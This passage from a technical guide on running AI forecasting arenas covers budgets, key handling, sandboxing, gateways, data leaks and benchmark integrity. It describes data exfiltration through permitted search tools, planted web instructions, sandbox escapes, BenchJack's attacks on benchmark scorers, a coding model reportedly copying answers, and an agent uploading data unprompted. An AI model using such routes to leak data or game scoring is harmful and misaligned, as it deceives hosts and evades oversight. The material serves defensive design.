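A 150-word limit on each rationale leaves enough room to explain a forecast, and it gives a free rider at most 60,000 words over 400 questions. Cutting the text after the run doesn't save money, because the provider has already charged for it.

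The last limit is a cap on spending for the whole season, which protects the host against mistakes in all the other limits. In the example arena, 300 entrants who each spent $400 would cost the host $120,000, but the host might set the cap at $60,000 because most runs will cost far less than $1. Attackers could then end the season early by using up the money. Dividing the cap into $150 per question prevents them from spending it all in the first weeks. If a question exceeds its share, the host should drop it for everyone, since scoring only the agents that ran first would be unfair.

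### When entrants bring their own keys

The Numinous competition on CrunchDAO avoids most of these costs because entrants supply their own provider keys. Entrants also have no reason to join just for model access, because they could buy the same calls directly. If an agent breaks a provider's rules, the provider will probably act against the entrant's account first.

Entrants still have to pay to run their agents, however, and the cost may keep some out. CrunchDAO requires at least 200 scored events to rank overall, which costs an entrant $20 at $0.10 per event and $600 at $3. If the $5,000 prize pool were split equally ten ways, each share would be $500. Entrants therefore have a reason to use cheap agents, and those who can afford to lose money have an advantage.

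The host also becomes responsible for protecting the keys. If entrants store them in their code, as CrunchDAO recommends, anyone who can read the code can read the keys, including staff who review submissions and anyone who obtains a backup. The agents send the key to the gateway in a header, a labelled field in each web request, so keys can also end up in the gateway's logs if it records complete requests. If 300 entrants each supply a key with a $100 spending limit, a thief who copies them all can spend up to $30,000.

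A safer design keeps keys out of the agent's code. The entrant enters the key once on a protected page, the host encrypts it, and the gateway adds it to requests that have passed the other checks. The agent never receives the key, so a hostile program or planted instruction can't make the agent reveal it. The gateway still has to decrypt the key to use it, which makes the gateway a valuable target.

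Entrants can reduce their risk by creating a separate key for the competition, setting a low spending limit on it and cancelling it afterwards. They should also check whether the provider allows them to give a key to a third party. The host needs to announce in advance how it will notify entrants of a leak and who will pay for stolen usage.

A host can also split the cost with entrants by giving each the same basic budget and letting those who want more use their own API keys in a separate ranking. The main ranking would then compare agents on equal budgets, and only entrants in the separate ranking would have to trust the host with a key.

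### Who loses under a tight cap

When entrants pay for their own models, cost can limit which ideas get tested. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus note that most entrants in the first quarter of 2025 did not use OpenAI's o1 because it was expensive. Metaculus's own simple o1 bot won that tournament. If the host pays for the models, entrants no longer face this limit, but a tight spending cap can still make the best model too expensive to run properly.

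It is unclear how much a cap would reduce accuracy. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers from Spring 2026, found only a weak link between cost per question and score (a correlation of 0.17, p = 0.30). The link with the number of model calls was similarly weak. These results come from about 40 bots whose makers chose how much to spend, so they don't show how an expensive bot would perform if a host forced it to spend less. In Fall 2025, prize winners averaged about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for the others.

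Equal token limits favour expensive models, because each token from Fable 5.2 costs the host 80 times as much as one from Haiku 5.5. An equal dollar limit lets entrants choose between a few calls to a strong model and many calls to a weak one. After ten searches, a $1 budget leaves enough for 22,500 output tokens from Fable 5.2 or 1.8 million from Haiku 5.5, ignoring input. The host can also let agents save money on easy questions and spend it on hard ones, as long as each run has a maximum.

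Timeouts can hurt a good agent's result by making it miss questions. In Spring 2026, Metaculus ranked bots by total score, and winstonBot finished 21st after forecasting 137 of the 297 questions, although its average score would have put it in the top five. The example arena treats a missed forecast as a forecast of 0.5, so an agent that averages 0.150 on the questions it answers but times out on 20 of 400 ends up with a worse score of 0.155. A slow provider may cause these timeouts through no fault of the entrant.

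A cap protects the host's money, but it gives attackers another way to change the ranking. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can use up its output limit on reasoning and return an incomplete or empty answer. A prize seeker could plant pages that exhaust rivals' budgets, so that they miss their forecasts, and tell their own agent to avoid those pages.

To prevent this, the host can ask each agent for a provisional forecast before it reads any news, and use that forecast if the run fails. On Fable 5.2, a call with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs less than four cents. The host can also reserve enough of the budget for a final call without tools, in which the agent has to answer from what it has already read. If a provider's outage caused the failure, the host should rerun the agent at its own expense, provided the question is still open and the agent gets the same evidence.

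## Isolating the run: containers, virtual machines and the network gateway

A spending cap works only if agents can't bypass the gateway that enforces it. In the example arena, the host can easily guarantee this because entrants submit only prompts. The model runs on its provider's computers, and the host's own program makes every model call and every search. None of the entrant's text runs as code on the host's machines, so limits on an agent's calls are enough and it doesn't need a machine of its own.

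An agent needs more isolation if it runs code, either because the entrant submitted a program, as on CrunchDAO, or because the host gave the model a tool that executes code, perhaps to fit a trend to unemployment figures. In both cases a stranger's commands run on the host's machines, where they could read files, contact other computers on the network or keep running after the forecast is in. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends a sandbox for agents that handle files, run commands, expose a service or continue earlier work. An agent that only reads a news summary and returns a number does none of these things, so a host should first decide whether to run code at all.

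A host that wants only a code tool can sandbox the tool and leave the rest of the agent outside. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) demonstrates the sandboxing software gVisor with three AI agents, one of which has a separate sandbox just for running code. In an arena, such a sandbox would hold a short calculation and its data, but not the conversation or the connection to the model.

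### Where each kind of sandbox draws the boundary

The kernel is the central part of the operating system and controls a machine's files, memory and network connections. A program that wants to open a file or send data has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

A container is a group of programs that can see only part of the machine. The kernel shows them only their own files, network connections and processes (running programs), and can limit how much memory and processor time they use. Docker, the best-known container software, also blocks some system calls by default, such as the one that reads the kernel's log. The remaining calls go to the kernel that everything on the machine shares, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to take over the machine, including other entrants' containers.

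gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, answers the agent's system calls itself, and makes a much smaller range of calls to the machine's real kernel. An attacker has to take control of gVisor first, and then find a flaw in the part of the real kernel that gVisor still uses. Perot and Chen let one agent run as root, the administrator account, because root inside a gVisor sandbox has no special rights outside it.

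A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. The processor keeps its memory separate from that of other virtual machines, so a hostile program that takes over the kernel can still be confined to its own virtual machine. Amazon built Firecracker to run many customers' short programs on the same hardware. It leaves out most of the devices that ordinary virtual machines imitate, so its machines start quickly and attackers have less code to attack. Docker now also uses small virtual machines in a product for running AI agents. It says an agent inside one has no direct access to the computer's other processes, Docker's own control program, or any files the user hasn't shared.

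| Sandbox | Kernel that answers the agent's program | What an attacker has to defeat | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The machine's own kernel | That kernel | Very little |
| gVisor | An intermediate kernel | gVisor, then the machine's kernel | Slower system calls, and some software needs changes |
| Firecracker | A separate kernel for each virtual machine | The software that runs the virtual machine | Memory for the extra kernel, and suitable hardware |

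The stronger sandboxes slow a forecasting agent down very little. Firecracker's specification sets a maximum of 125 milliseconds for starting a small virtual machine and 5 MiB for Firecracker's own memory use. If the example arena accepted programs, starting a new virtual machine for each of the 120,000 runs would add at most about four hours to a season's 2,000 hours of running time, assuming one minute per run.

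gVisor's cost depends on what the program does. In 2019, *The True Cost of Containing*, a study of gVisor's performance, found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening a file took 216 times as long in the worst case. Google has reworked gVisor since then. Even at a full millisecond per file, a Python program that opens 2,000 library files when it starts would lose only two seconds. Forecasting agents spend most of their time waiting for models and search services, which gVisor doesn't slow down.

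Compatibility may cause more trouble than speed. Perot and Chen found that a common way for containers to find each other by name did not work with gVisor's network, so they had to assign fixed addresses. Firecracker runs ordinary Linux and has fewer such problems, but it needs access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented cloud machines don't offer. gVisor runs on almost any Linux machine, and Perot and Chen report that one of their agents also works in gVisor on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer.

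Tangle's *Sandboxing and Safety*, the documentation of a network whose operators run other people's software, describes ordinary containers as suitable for most workloads and suggests gVisor where escapes are a concern. Escapes are a concern in an arena because the host doesn't know who wrote the programs and some entrants badly want the prize. Researchers have shown that programs can escape from weakly configured sandboxes. Because the difference in running costs is so small, a host that accepts programs has little reason to rely on a plain container.

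Public descriptions of existing competitions give little detail about which boundary they use. TAO Daily's *Numinous Uses Competing AI Agents to Predict the Future Better Than Humans* reports that agents on the Numinous network run in Docker containers with resource limits and a small budget for API calls, without giving figures. ORO's *Overview* describes an "isolated Docker sandbox" for a Bittensor competition between shopping agents. Docker can start a container with or without gVisor, depending on a single setting, so knowing that a competition uses Docker isn't enough to identify its boundary.

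In both competitions, participants called validators run and score the agents on their own machines, and each validator has to isolate the agents properly. An attacker who wants to steal something every validator holds, such as unpublished questions, needs to break out on only one machine, and the most carelessly configured one is the easiest target.

### One request through the gateway

In the competition that CrunchDAO runs for Numinous, the gateway is a program's only route to the outside. A request for a model's opinion passes through it as follows:

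1. CrunchDAO calls the entrant's program and gives it the question, the deadline and a run identifier, a code that belongs to this run.
2. The program can't contact OpenAI directly. It sends its request to the gateway, whose address CrunchDAO has set inside the sandbox. The request names the service and the model, and includes the run identifier and the entrant's OpenAI key.
3. The gateway checks the request. Without a run identifier, or if this question's rules don't allow the service, the request fails.
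4. The gateway passes the request on to OpenAI, records the cost under the run identifier and sends the reply back to the program.
5. The program may make more requests. When it has finished, it returns a probability to CrunchDAO.

CrunchDAO approves eleven services, including OpenAI, the routing service OpenRouter, several search and news services, and a "public data proxy" for free sources of sports, weather and economic data. This is an allow-list, which blocks every destination not on it. A list of forbidden destinations fails as soon as an attacker sets up a server that isn't on it.

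Including the run identifier in every request lets the gateway add up the cost of a run's calls and block further calls once the total reaches the $1 budget. Microsoft points out that most gateways handle each request separately, without tracking which ones belong to the same run.

An identifier sent by the entrant's program doesn't prove where a request came from. An agent that learned the identifier of a rival's run could use up the rival's budget. The host should therefore make identifiers long and random, cancel each one when its run ends, and have the gateway check that each request comes from the sandbox its identifier belongs to.

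CrunchDAO's gateway also enforces the rules of the competition. According to CrunchDAO's *Numinous Crunch Starter Package*, each question belongs to either the Main track or the Signal track. Agents may use every service on Main questions but only some on Signal questions, which carry 65% of the weight in the final score. If an agent calls a forbidden service on a Signal question, the gateway blocks the call and the prediction fails, so enforcement doesn't depend on entrants' honesty. An agent with questions open on both tracks might try to label a Signal request with a Main identifier, which is another reason to tie each identifier to one sandbox.

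Entrants can test their programs on their own computers with a public copy of the gateway, identical to the one used in the competition. This lets honest entrants find mistakes before they lose forecasts to them. Attackers can also study the gateway's behaviour for weeks without submitting anything, so its safety mustn't depend on keeping its design secret.

Instead of a gateway, some sandbox software offers a list of web domains that the agent may contact. Docker's *Kits* describes packages of settings that include such a list. A list is easier to set up than a gateway but less precise, because the agent may be able to use everything on an allowed domain, including any page that accepts uploads. A gateway can allow a search while refusing an upload to the same company's servers, and it can check which model the agent requests and how long the request is.

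### Keeping keys out of the sandbox

Some sandbox software already uses the safer design recommended earlier, in which the agent never receives an API key. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* (2026) explains how the company's sandbox, OpenShell, does this. The agent sends its model calls to a local address. A router intercepts each call, removes any credentials the agent attached, adds the real key and forwards the call to the model. NVIDIA also advises operators to block direct connections to model providers, so that all calls must go through the router.

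Removing the agent's own credentials prevents it from cheating by charging calls to an account outside the host's budget and using more of a model than its rivals. The owner of that account might otherwise also be able to read the calls afterwards in the provider's logs.

NVIDIA describes the router as part of the sandbox. A host that runs strangers' programs should check that those programs can't read the router's memory, or put the component that holds the key outside the sandbox. Docker, for example, keeps credentials outside the virtual machine and sends requests through a proxy.

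In the CrunchDAO competition, by contrast, the keys are in the entrant's code, inside the sandbox. CrunchDAO uses a different header name for each provider so that a program doesn't send its OpenAI key to Perplexity by mistake, but this doesn't protect the keys from someone who takes over the sandbox.

An arena can charge entrants for their model calls without putting keys in their code. ORO has an entrant authorise the use of an account at Chutes, a model provider, and *Store Chutes OAuth refresh token* describes how ORO's backend stores the resulting token. A server can use this type of token to request short-lived passes from the provider, and the agent's code never has to contain the token. ORO's stored tokens would still be valuable to an attacker, but breaking out of one sandbox doesn't give access to them.

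Keys in code are especially dangerous if the code is public. ClawHub's *Numinous Tools*, a guide to the Numinous network's public services, gives an address where anyone can read an agent's code without logging in. Numinous publishes the code so that entrants can learn from each other. CrunchDAO's documentation doesn't mention publishing entries, but an entrant who moves a program from CrunchDAO to Numinous should first remove any keys from the code.

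Keeping a key out of the sandbox prevents theft but not misuse. Docker says that a program in its sandbox can't read the private SSH key a programmer uses to log in to other computers, but can request signatures made with it. A hostile program could therefore log in to those computers while the sandbox is running. In an arena, an agent that can use the host's model key only through a gateway can waste its $1 budget, but one that steals the key can spend until somebody notices or the account reaches its limit, which might be the whole season's $60,000.

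### How data can leave through a permitted tool

Perot and Chen saw how easily data can leave a working sandbox. They asked an agent to take a screenshot of a website, but the chat window could not display it. Without being told to, the agent uploaded the picture to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. This did no harm because the website was public. gVisor had worked correctly, since it isolates a program from the machine, but the agent had permission to use the web.

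A strict allow-list would have blocked that upload, but it would not stop an agent from hiding data in a request to an approved service. In the example arena, an agent may send ten search phrases of up to 200 characters each per run. That is up to 2,000 characters per run and 800,000 over 400 questions, or roughly 130,000 words.

The data are useful to an attacker only if the attacker can read them somewhere. A search company that receives a strange phrase will not pass it on to an entrant. But there are other ways to get it:

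- A tool that opens arbitrary web pages can leak data through their addresses, as already described.
- Some public-data services accept contributions as well as questions, and the attacker can read what the agent has posted.
- When entrants supply their own API keys, the requests appear on their own accounts. Some providers let customers look up the text of past requests, so a model call can carry data straight to the entrant.

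The last of these matters most in a competition like CrunchDAO's. The gateway can't block it without blocking the model calls that agents need.

The harm from a leak depends on what the sandbox contains. In an ordinary arena the questions are public and rivals' files are stored elsewhere, so a hostile agent has little to leak except its own entrant's work. But an instruction planted on a web page might cause an honest entrant's agent to include its system prompt, or a forecast that is still sealed, in its next search.

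The risks are greater when agents can see private data. Numinous says an advantage of its design is that agents can work with private datasets inside a sandbox without exposing them further. This holds only if the agents have no outside tools while they can see the data. With the ten searches above, a hostile agent could leak a small dataset in one season. Even without tools, an agent can leak some of the data through its forecasts and rationales, so a host should publish neither in full if the data are valuable.

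A host can narrow the channel by replacing free text with choices. A search phrase of 200 random letters and numerals carries about 1,200 bits of information. If the economic data tool accepts only a choice from a list of 1,000 statistical series, each request carries about 10 bits, but entrants can't look up a series that the host left out. For news, the frozen packet of evidence discussed earlier closes the channel completely, because agents have nothing to search for. ORO's competition gets the same benefit by having its shopping agents search a frozen catalogue.

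Logs of outgoing requests help the host discover leaks, but mostly after they happen. Long strings of random characters are easy to notice, but it is harder to spot a message that an agent encodes over a season by choosing between "latest" and "recent" in its requests.

### A minimal configuration

The following settings would suit an arena like the example if it accepted programs. The numbers are starting points that the host should adjust after a trial run.

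| Setting | Reason |
|---|---|
| The program runs under an account without administrator rights | Many attacks on a kernel need administrator rights to begin with |
| Files are read-only, apart from a 100 MB temporary folder | The program can't alter its libraries or fill the machine's disk |
| No network by default, only a connection to the gateway | The program can't reach the host's databases, other sandboxes or outside servers, or hide data in lookups of domain names |
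| At most 64 processes | A program that endlessly starts copies of itself can't freeze the machine |
| One processor core and 1 GB of memory | An agent can't slow down its rivals and make them miss the deadline |
| Ten minutes per run | A program that hangs doesn't occupy the machine, and the host knows when all forecasts will be in |
| The host deletes the sandbox after each run | No notes or background programs are left for the next run |
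| Entrants share no folders, keys or memory | An agent that takes over its sandbox finds only its own entrant's files |

Ten minutes is generous, since ClawHub puts the typical time for a forecast from the Numinous network at 25 to 120 seconds. An example for coding agents in GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* allows 30 minutes for the whole job and five minutes for each tool call. A separate time limit on each tool call would be useful in an arena too, because one slow search could otherwise use up the agent's ten minutes.

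The memory limit determines how many agents can run at once. Running all 300 together would need 300 GB, while running them in six groups of 50 would need 50 GB and take at most an hour in total. But agents in the last group may see news published after the first group finished. The host should shuffle the order for each question so that no entrant gets the latest news every time.

When agents run code, each run needs a new sandbox, not just an empty folder. Cloudflare, which rents out sandboxes, recommends a separate one for each user when the code is untrusted. In an arena, one per user isn't enough, because a program that an outsider corrupted during one question would still be there for the next 399. For a benchmark of programming tasks, NVIDIA runs each problem in a new container and keeps the server that forwards model calls outside it. This setup would also work for forecasting questions.

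Entrants' programs often need extra software libraries, which they can't download without a network connection. The host can install them before the season, but installing a library can run code. Perot and Chen faced this problem with a web browser from a project they had no reason to trust. They built it in a temporary gVisor sandbox, copied out the finished package and deleted the sandbox. The sandbox protected the machine during the build but didn't make the browser trustworthy, so they also ran the browser in gVisor.

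Optional features can undo these settings. Docker offers a folder where agents can read and write "skills" (reusable instructions) that persist between sessions. In an arena, this would let one entrant's agent leave instructions for another's, though it may be convenient for a programmer working alone. A host that copies an example from the internet may also copy shortcuts meant only for demonstration. Perot and Chen, for instance, switched off authentication to keep their demonstration simple, and warn readers not to do so in real use.

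The host should test the finished sandbox with a harmless program of its own. The program tries to contact an outside address, change a library, use 2 GB of memory and leave a file for the next run, and the host checks that each attempt fails. Repeating the test after every software update takes a few minutes and can reveal a setting that has changed unnoticed. The test can't reveal unknown flaws in the kernel or gVisor, so the scorer should run on a different machine.

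### What the host still can't tell from a forecast

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, but it doesn't prevent dishonest forecasts. CrunchDAO lets entrants update their programs at any time, so they can write their own estimates into the code without breaking the sandbox's rules, just as they could write them into a prompt that the host hasn't frozen. They have the most opportunity to do this on slow geopolitical questions, because Numinous asks for several predictions before the outcome is known.

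Isolation doesn't ensure that an agent's rationale reflects how it reached its forecast either. In the CrunchDAO competition, a language model grades each agent's reasoning, and these grades count for 45% of the final score. CrunchDAO warns that agents which merely relay the market's probability will lose points. But a program can fetch the market price and then have a model write a convincing argument for it, and the traffic through the gateway would look like ordinary research.

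The host cannot infer that two agents have different owners just because they are well isolated. One person could register both and give them opposite forecasts on a few uncertain questions, so that one of them is likely to gain.

A sandbox also can't correct the host's mistakes about what to allow inside it. An agent can score almost perfectly without escaping the sandbox if the files supplied with a question include its outcome, or if an approved service still responds to queries after the event has happened.

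## Keeping outcomes and the scorer out of the agent's reach

An agent can get an excellent score without forecasting anything if it learns the outcome before it answers or tampers with the scorer.

The best evidence on tampering comes from AI evaluations that don't involve forecasting. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to look for ways to cheat on a benchmark. The paper tests BenchJack on ten benchmarks in which AI agents fix software, browse websites or operate a computer.

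### How BenchJack cheated on ten benchmarks

BenchJack's coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs and where the scorer reads something that the tested agent could have changed. It then searches for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an attack and runs it. The attack has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions available to the tested agent, so BenchJack can't edit the results from outside.

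BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, its attack worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks. Because BenchJack was designed to cheat, these results show that cheating is possible, not how often models do it. Wang and colleagues also cite a case from ordinary use. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reportedly scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, but copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' recorded history.

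The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how exposed it is. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, and a single flaw that affected all tasks was enough for a near-perfect score. Successful attacks most often exploited an environment that the agent shared with the scorer, or a scorer that accepted results the agent could alter.

Repairing a benchmark often failed to prevent new attacks. A second coding agent patched the flaws, which stopped almost all the original attacks, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, the share of tasks it could cheat on had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on all four. BenchJack found no further attacks on OSWorld and WebArena, though some may remain.

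On the other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack largely bypassed the patches. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. Those that patches could secure had features such as strong isolation and a fixed format for results, whereas some of the others ran the agent and the scorer in the same process. An arena host should therefore separate the agent from the scorer before the first season, because later patches may not be enough to secure a shared environment.

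### The same flaws in a forecasting arena

The table applies BenchJack's eight classes to an agent that only returns one probability and to one that also runs code on the host's machines.

| Class of flaw | Agent that returns one probability | Agent that runs code |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure: agent and scorer share an environment | Does not apply | Applies if the scorer runs in the same sandbox or on the same machine |
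| Answers shipped with the test | Applies if the question data or search results contain the outcome | Also applies to files in the sandbox |
| Remote code execution: the scorer runs the agent's output as a program | Applies only if the parser executes the reply | Applies only if the parser executes the reply |
| Instructions to an AI judge | Applies only if a model grades the rationale | Applies only if a model grades the rationale |
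| Weak string matching: an answer earns points for containing certain words | Does not apply to a number | Does not apply to a number |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Applies, for example if the scorer skips missing forecasts | Applies in the same way, and a program can crash on purpose |
| Trusting output that the agent controls | Applies if the scorer uses a time, question number or market price reported by the agent | Also applies to logs and files that the program can write |
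| Excessive permissions | Applies only to the tools the host provides | Also applies to administrator rights, files and network access |

Only isolation failure strictly requires code, but code makes excessive permissions much more dangerous. If an arena asked for a written answer, such as the name of an election winner, an agent could exploit weak string matching by listing every candidate.

A forecasting arena can separate the agent from the scorer more completely than a coding benchmark can. A coding benchmark has to run the agent's repaired program to check whether the repair worked. A forecasting scorer needs only a number from the agent, and usually uses it days or weeks after the agent has finished.

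In the example arena, the host's program would record the entrant, the question, the probability and the arrival time in a database that accepts new entries but no changes. It would then delete the sandbox, if there was one. Once the outcome was known, a scorer on another machine would read the database and calculate the Brier score. By then nothing the entrant wrote would be running, and the machines that run agents would have no access to the outcomes or the scorer.

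This separation doesn't correct mistakes in the scoring logic. One common mistake is to leave failed runs out of the average. Suppose an agent would average 0.10 on 300 easy questions and 0.30 on 100 hard ones, for an overall score of 0.15. If it crashes on the hard ones and the scorer skips them, its score improves to 0.10. The example arena instead treats a missing forecast as 0.5.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing a benchmark with a null agent, which returns empty replies and should earn no points. A forecasting host can similarly run agents whose correct scores it knows in advance, so that any other score reveals an error in the scorer. An agent that always answers 0.5 must get a Brier score of exactly 0.25, and one that never answers must get whatever the rules prescribe for missing forecasts. If the arena also measures edge, meaning the market price's average Brier score minus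 the agent's, an agent that copies the recorded price must have an edge of exactly zero.

### Live questions that are already decided

Live questions prevent most leaks of outcomes, but only if every forecast is made before the event. A question's closing date doesn't guarantee that. If OpenAI had filed its S-1 on March 3, the question of whether it would file before March 15 could have stayed open for another 12 days, and an agent forecasting on March 4 could have found the answer in the news.

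The host should therefore set a forecasting deadline soon after it publishes a question and well before the event is likely to happen. If the event still happens before the last forecast arrives, the host should drop the question for everyone, since the agents that ran later may have known the answer.

Late submissions have the same effect. If an agent that averages 0.150 answers 20 of the 400 questions after the outcomes are known, and gets those exactly right, its average improves to about 0.143. The host should judge lateness by when the complete forecast arrives on its own clock, because an entrant can write any time into a file. If the host runs the agents, it should also cut off their searches at the deadline, so that an agent that starts a minute before the deadline can't keep reading the news after it.

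A long submission window gives some entrants an advantage even if nobody is late. ForecastBench teams have a whole day, so a team that uploads in the last hour can use almost 24 hours of news that was not available to a team that uploaded at the start. A shorter window is fairer, but it makes a brief outage more likely to cause an honest entrant to miss the deadline.

The choice of which questions to score can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a dataset of past questions that included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The dataset contained only questions that had resolved by January 2024, and a No could not have resolved until 2036, so the answer had to be Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were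 trivial for a forecaster who knew that they had already resolved.

The same problem can arise in a live arena. In Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov leave out any market that has not resolved by the time of scoring. Suppose an arena with this rule asks in 2026 whether something will happen by 2030, and scores the season in December. If only an early Yes can settle the question by then, a forecast of 1 scores a perfect 0 if the event happens and isn't counted otherwise. An honest forecast of 0.05 would score 0.90 if the event happened. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer can be checked at the time of scoring, but this excludes many long-range questions.

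An out-of-date market price can make an agent look better than the market, even though it does not reveal the outcome. Suppose the host records a price of 0.40 in the morning, news then raises the price to 0.90, and an agent copies the new price in the afternoon. If 0.90 is the right probability, the agent's expected edge on that question is (0.90 − 0.40)² = 0.25, although the agent did no forecasting of its own. Ten such questions out of 400 would raise its average edge by about 0.006.

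Foresight Arena avoids this by recording the mid-price at the forecasting deadline. The mid-price is halfway between the best current offers to buy and to sell. It is safer than the price of the last trade, which may be days old in a quiet market. Recording at the deadline slightly disadvantages an agent that forecasts much earlier, because the market has had longer to react to the news.

### Why tests on past questions leak

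Waiting for events is slow, so hosts and entrants also use backtests, in which an agent answers past questions as if it did not know the outcomes. A host might use one to check that a new submission works or to shorten a long list of entrants. Outcomes can leak into a backtest through the agent's searches or the model's training data.

Restricting a search engine to older pages does not stop the first kind of leak. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on 393 past Metaculus questions, limiting each search to pages from before the question opened. They used a language model to judge whether the pages contained later information.

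| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had kept their original date after an update, and others gave a wrong date for their last update. On some pages, the main article was old, but a list of related stories contained a recent headline. A page could also reveal an answer by not mentioning an event. One question asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the search returned a history of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

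El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaks helped. On 93 questions where Google had returned a page containing the answer, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks. This improvement came without any attempt to cheat. An entrant seeking a prize who recognised a backtest could tell the agent to search for the result.

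Search rankings can reveal later information even after the pages containing it are removed, because the search engine ranks the old pages using current data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A single leaked article can decide a forecast. In an example from *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, an article published after the cutoff raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's probability from 0% to 92%. The benchmark uses AI fact-checkers to catch such articles, but human experts still found later information in 8 of 500 samples (1.6%).

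### Frozen archives and screened searches

The safest backtest uses an archive in which every document has a reliable date. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) built one from about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. Whenever an agent searches or opens a post, the database itself checks the post's date against the question's cutoff, so no request from the agent can bypass the limit. *FutureSim* (2026) instead runs agents in a sandbox where they can read articles only from one folder. The host's program adds articles to that folder as the simulated date advances.

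Searching still helped when models could not see later posts. Ye and colleagues tested nine models on 216 past Polymarket questions and found that access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight, by up to 23%. But they kept only questions for which the archive held strong evidence for the correct answer, so the improvement could be smaller on questions chosen without knowing the outcomes.

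An archive also leaves out most of the web. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combined an archive of 20 million news pages with a screened web search. A language model read each web page and withheld any that contained later information or whose date remained unclear. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages as containing later information. When the same model reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found 14 (0.5%) that it had wrongly let through.

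Searches by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models tested, led to about 250 page reviews per question, so even a 0.5% rate would let through roughly one page with later information per question. Most such pages probably contain nothing about the outcome, and the scores suggest that the leaks had little effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, agents with only the screened search scored at most 1.5 points higher (about 0.012 in Brier score) than agents with only the archive. That gap includes the benefit of legitimate pages that the archive lacked.

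The screening model should not have access to the question's answer, because a filter that has it can change the evidence in a way that depends on what happened later. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) does have the answer. Wang, Wang and Deng report that it withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome.

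Official statistics need the same care as web pages, because agencies often revise them. An AI system developed at Google appeared to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions 11% better than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecast. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) attribute almost all of that gain to the backtest's use of revised data that forecasters in the original competition did not have. The two did equally well where later revisions had changed the latest figure by at most 1%, but Google's system did 31% better where revisions had changed it by more than a quarter.

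A revised version of the system later submitted its forecasts in real time and topped the leaderboards for all three diseases it covered. Most of the method's advantage in the flawed backtest for that season wasn't real, but this didn't show that the method was bad. A live arena avoids this problem, but its rules should still specify whether the first published figure or a later revision settles a question.

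### Outcomes in the training data

A model may also have learned the outcome in training, and no archive can prevent that. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model the effect of a partial memory. Let h be the forecast the model would have made honestly, y the outcome (0 or 1), and w the strength of the memory, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The model's forecast is then:

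p = (1 − w) × h + w × y

The error is multiplied by 1 − w, so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². If the honest forecast was 0.30 and the event happened, the Brier score is 0.49. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.65 and the score falls to about 0.12. Giving the remembered outcome a weight of 0.5 therefore produces three quarters of the improvement that a weight of 1 would.

A common test for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this test can wrongly flag a model that has not memorised any outcomes. They gave five leading models questions that had all resolved after their cutoffs, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older half. A model's training data runs up to its cutoff, so its information is more current for questions that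 resolve soon afterwards. A host should not disqualify anyone based on this test.

Paleka and colleagues note that developers publish a model's cutoff date to warn users about outdated answers, and that the model may know about some later events. The release date is a safer limit on what the model knows, provided that the developer doesn't change the model or its hidden instructions afterwards. The host should also switch off any search tool built into the model, as Wang, Wang and Deng did. Otherwise the model can look up the answer without using the host's screened search.

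Because of all these leaks, a host should use backtests to find broken agents and rank entrants only on live questions.

### Sealing a forecast until the deadline

Even on a live question, rivals may copy a forecast that they can see before the deadline, and a dishonest host could change one afterwards. Commit-reveal protects against both by having entrants submit their forecasts in sealed form first and open them later. It relies on hashes, the short codes that can also identify a file of model weights. The same text always gives the same hash, but the only practical way to get from the hash back to the text is to guess the text and check. In Foresight Arena, where a round has about seven markets, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the following steps:

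1. The agent chooses a probability for each market and writes it as a whole number from 0 to 10,000, so that 0.30 becomes 3,000.
2. It generates a salt, which is a random secret of 32 bytes.
3. It computes the hash of the round's number, all its forecasts and the salt.
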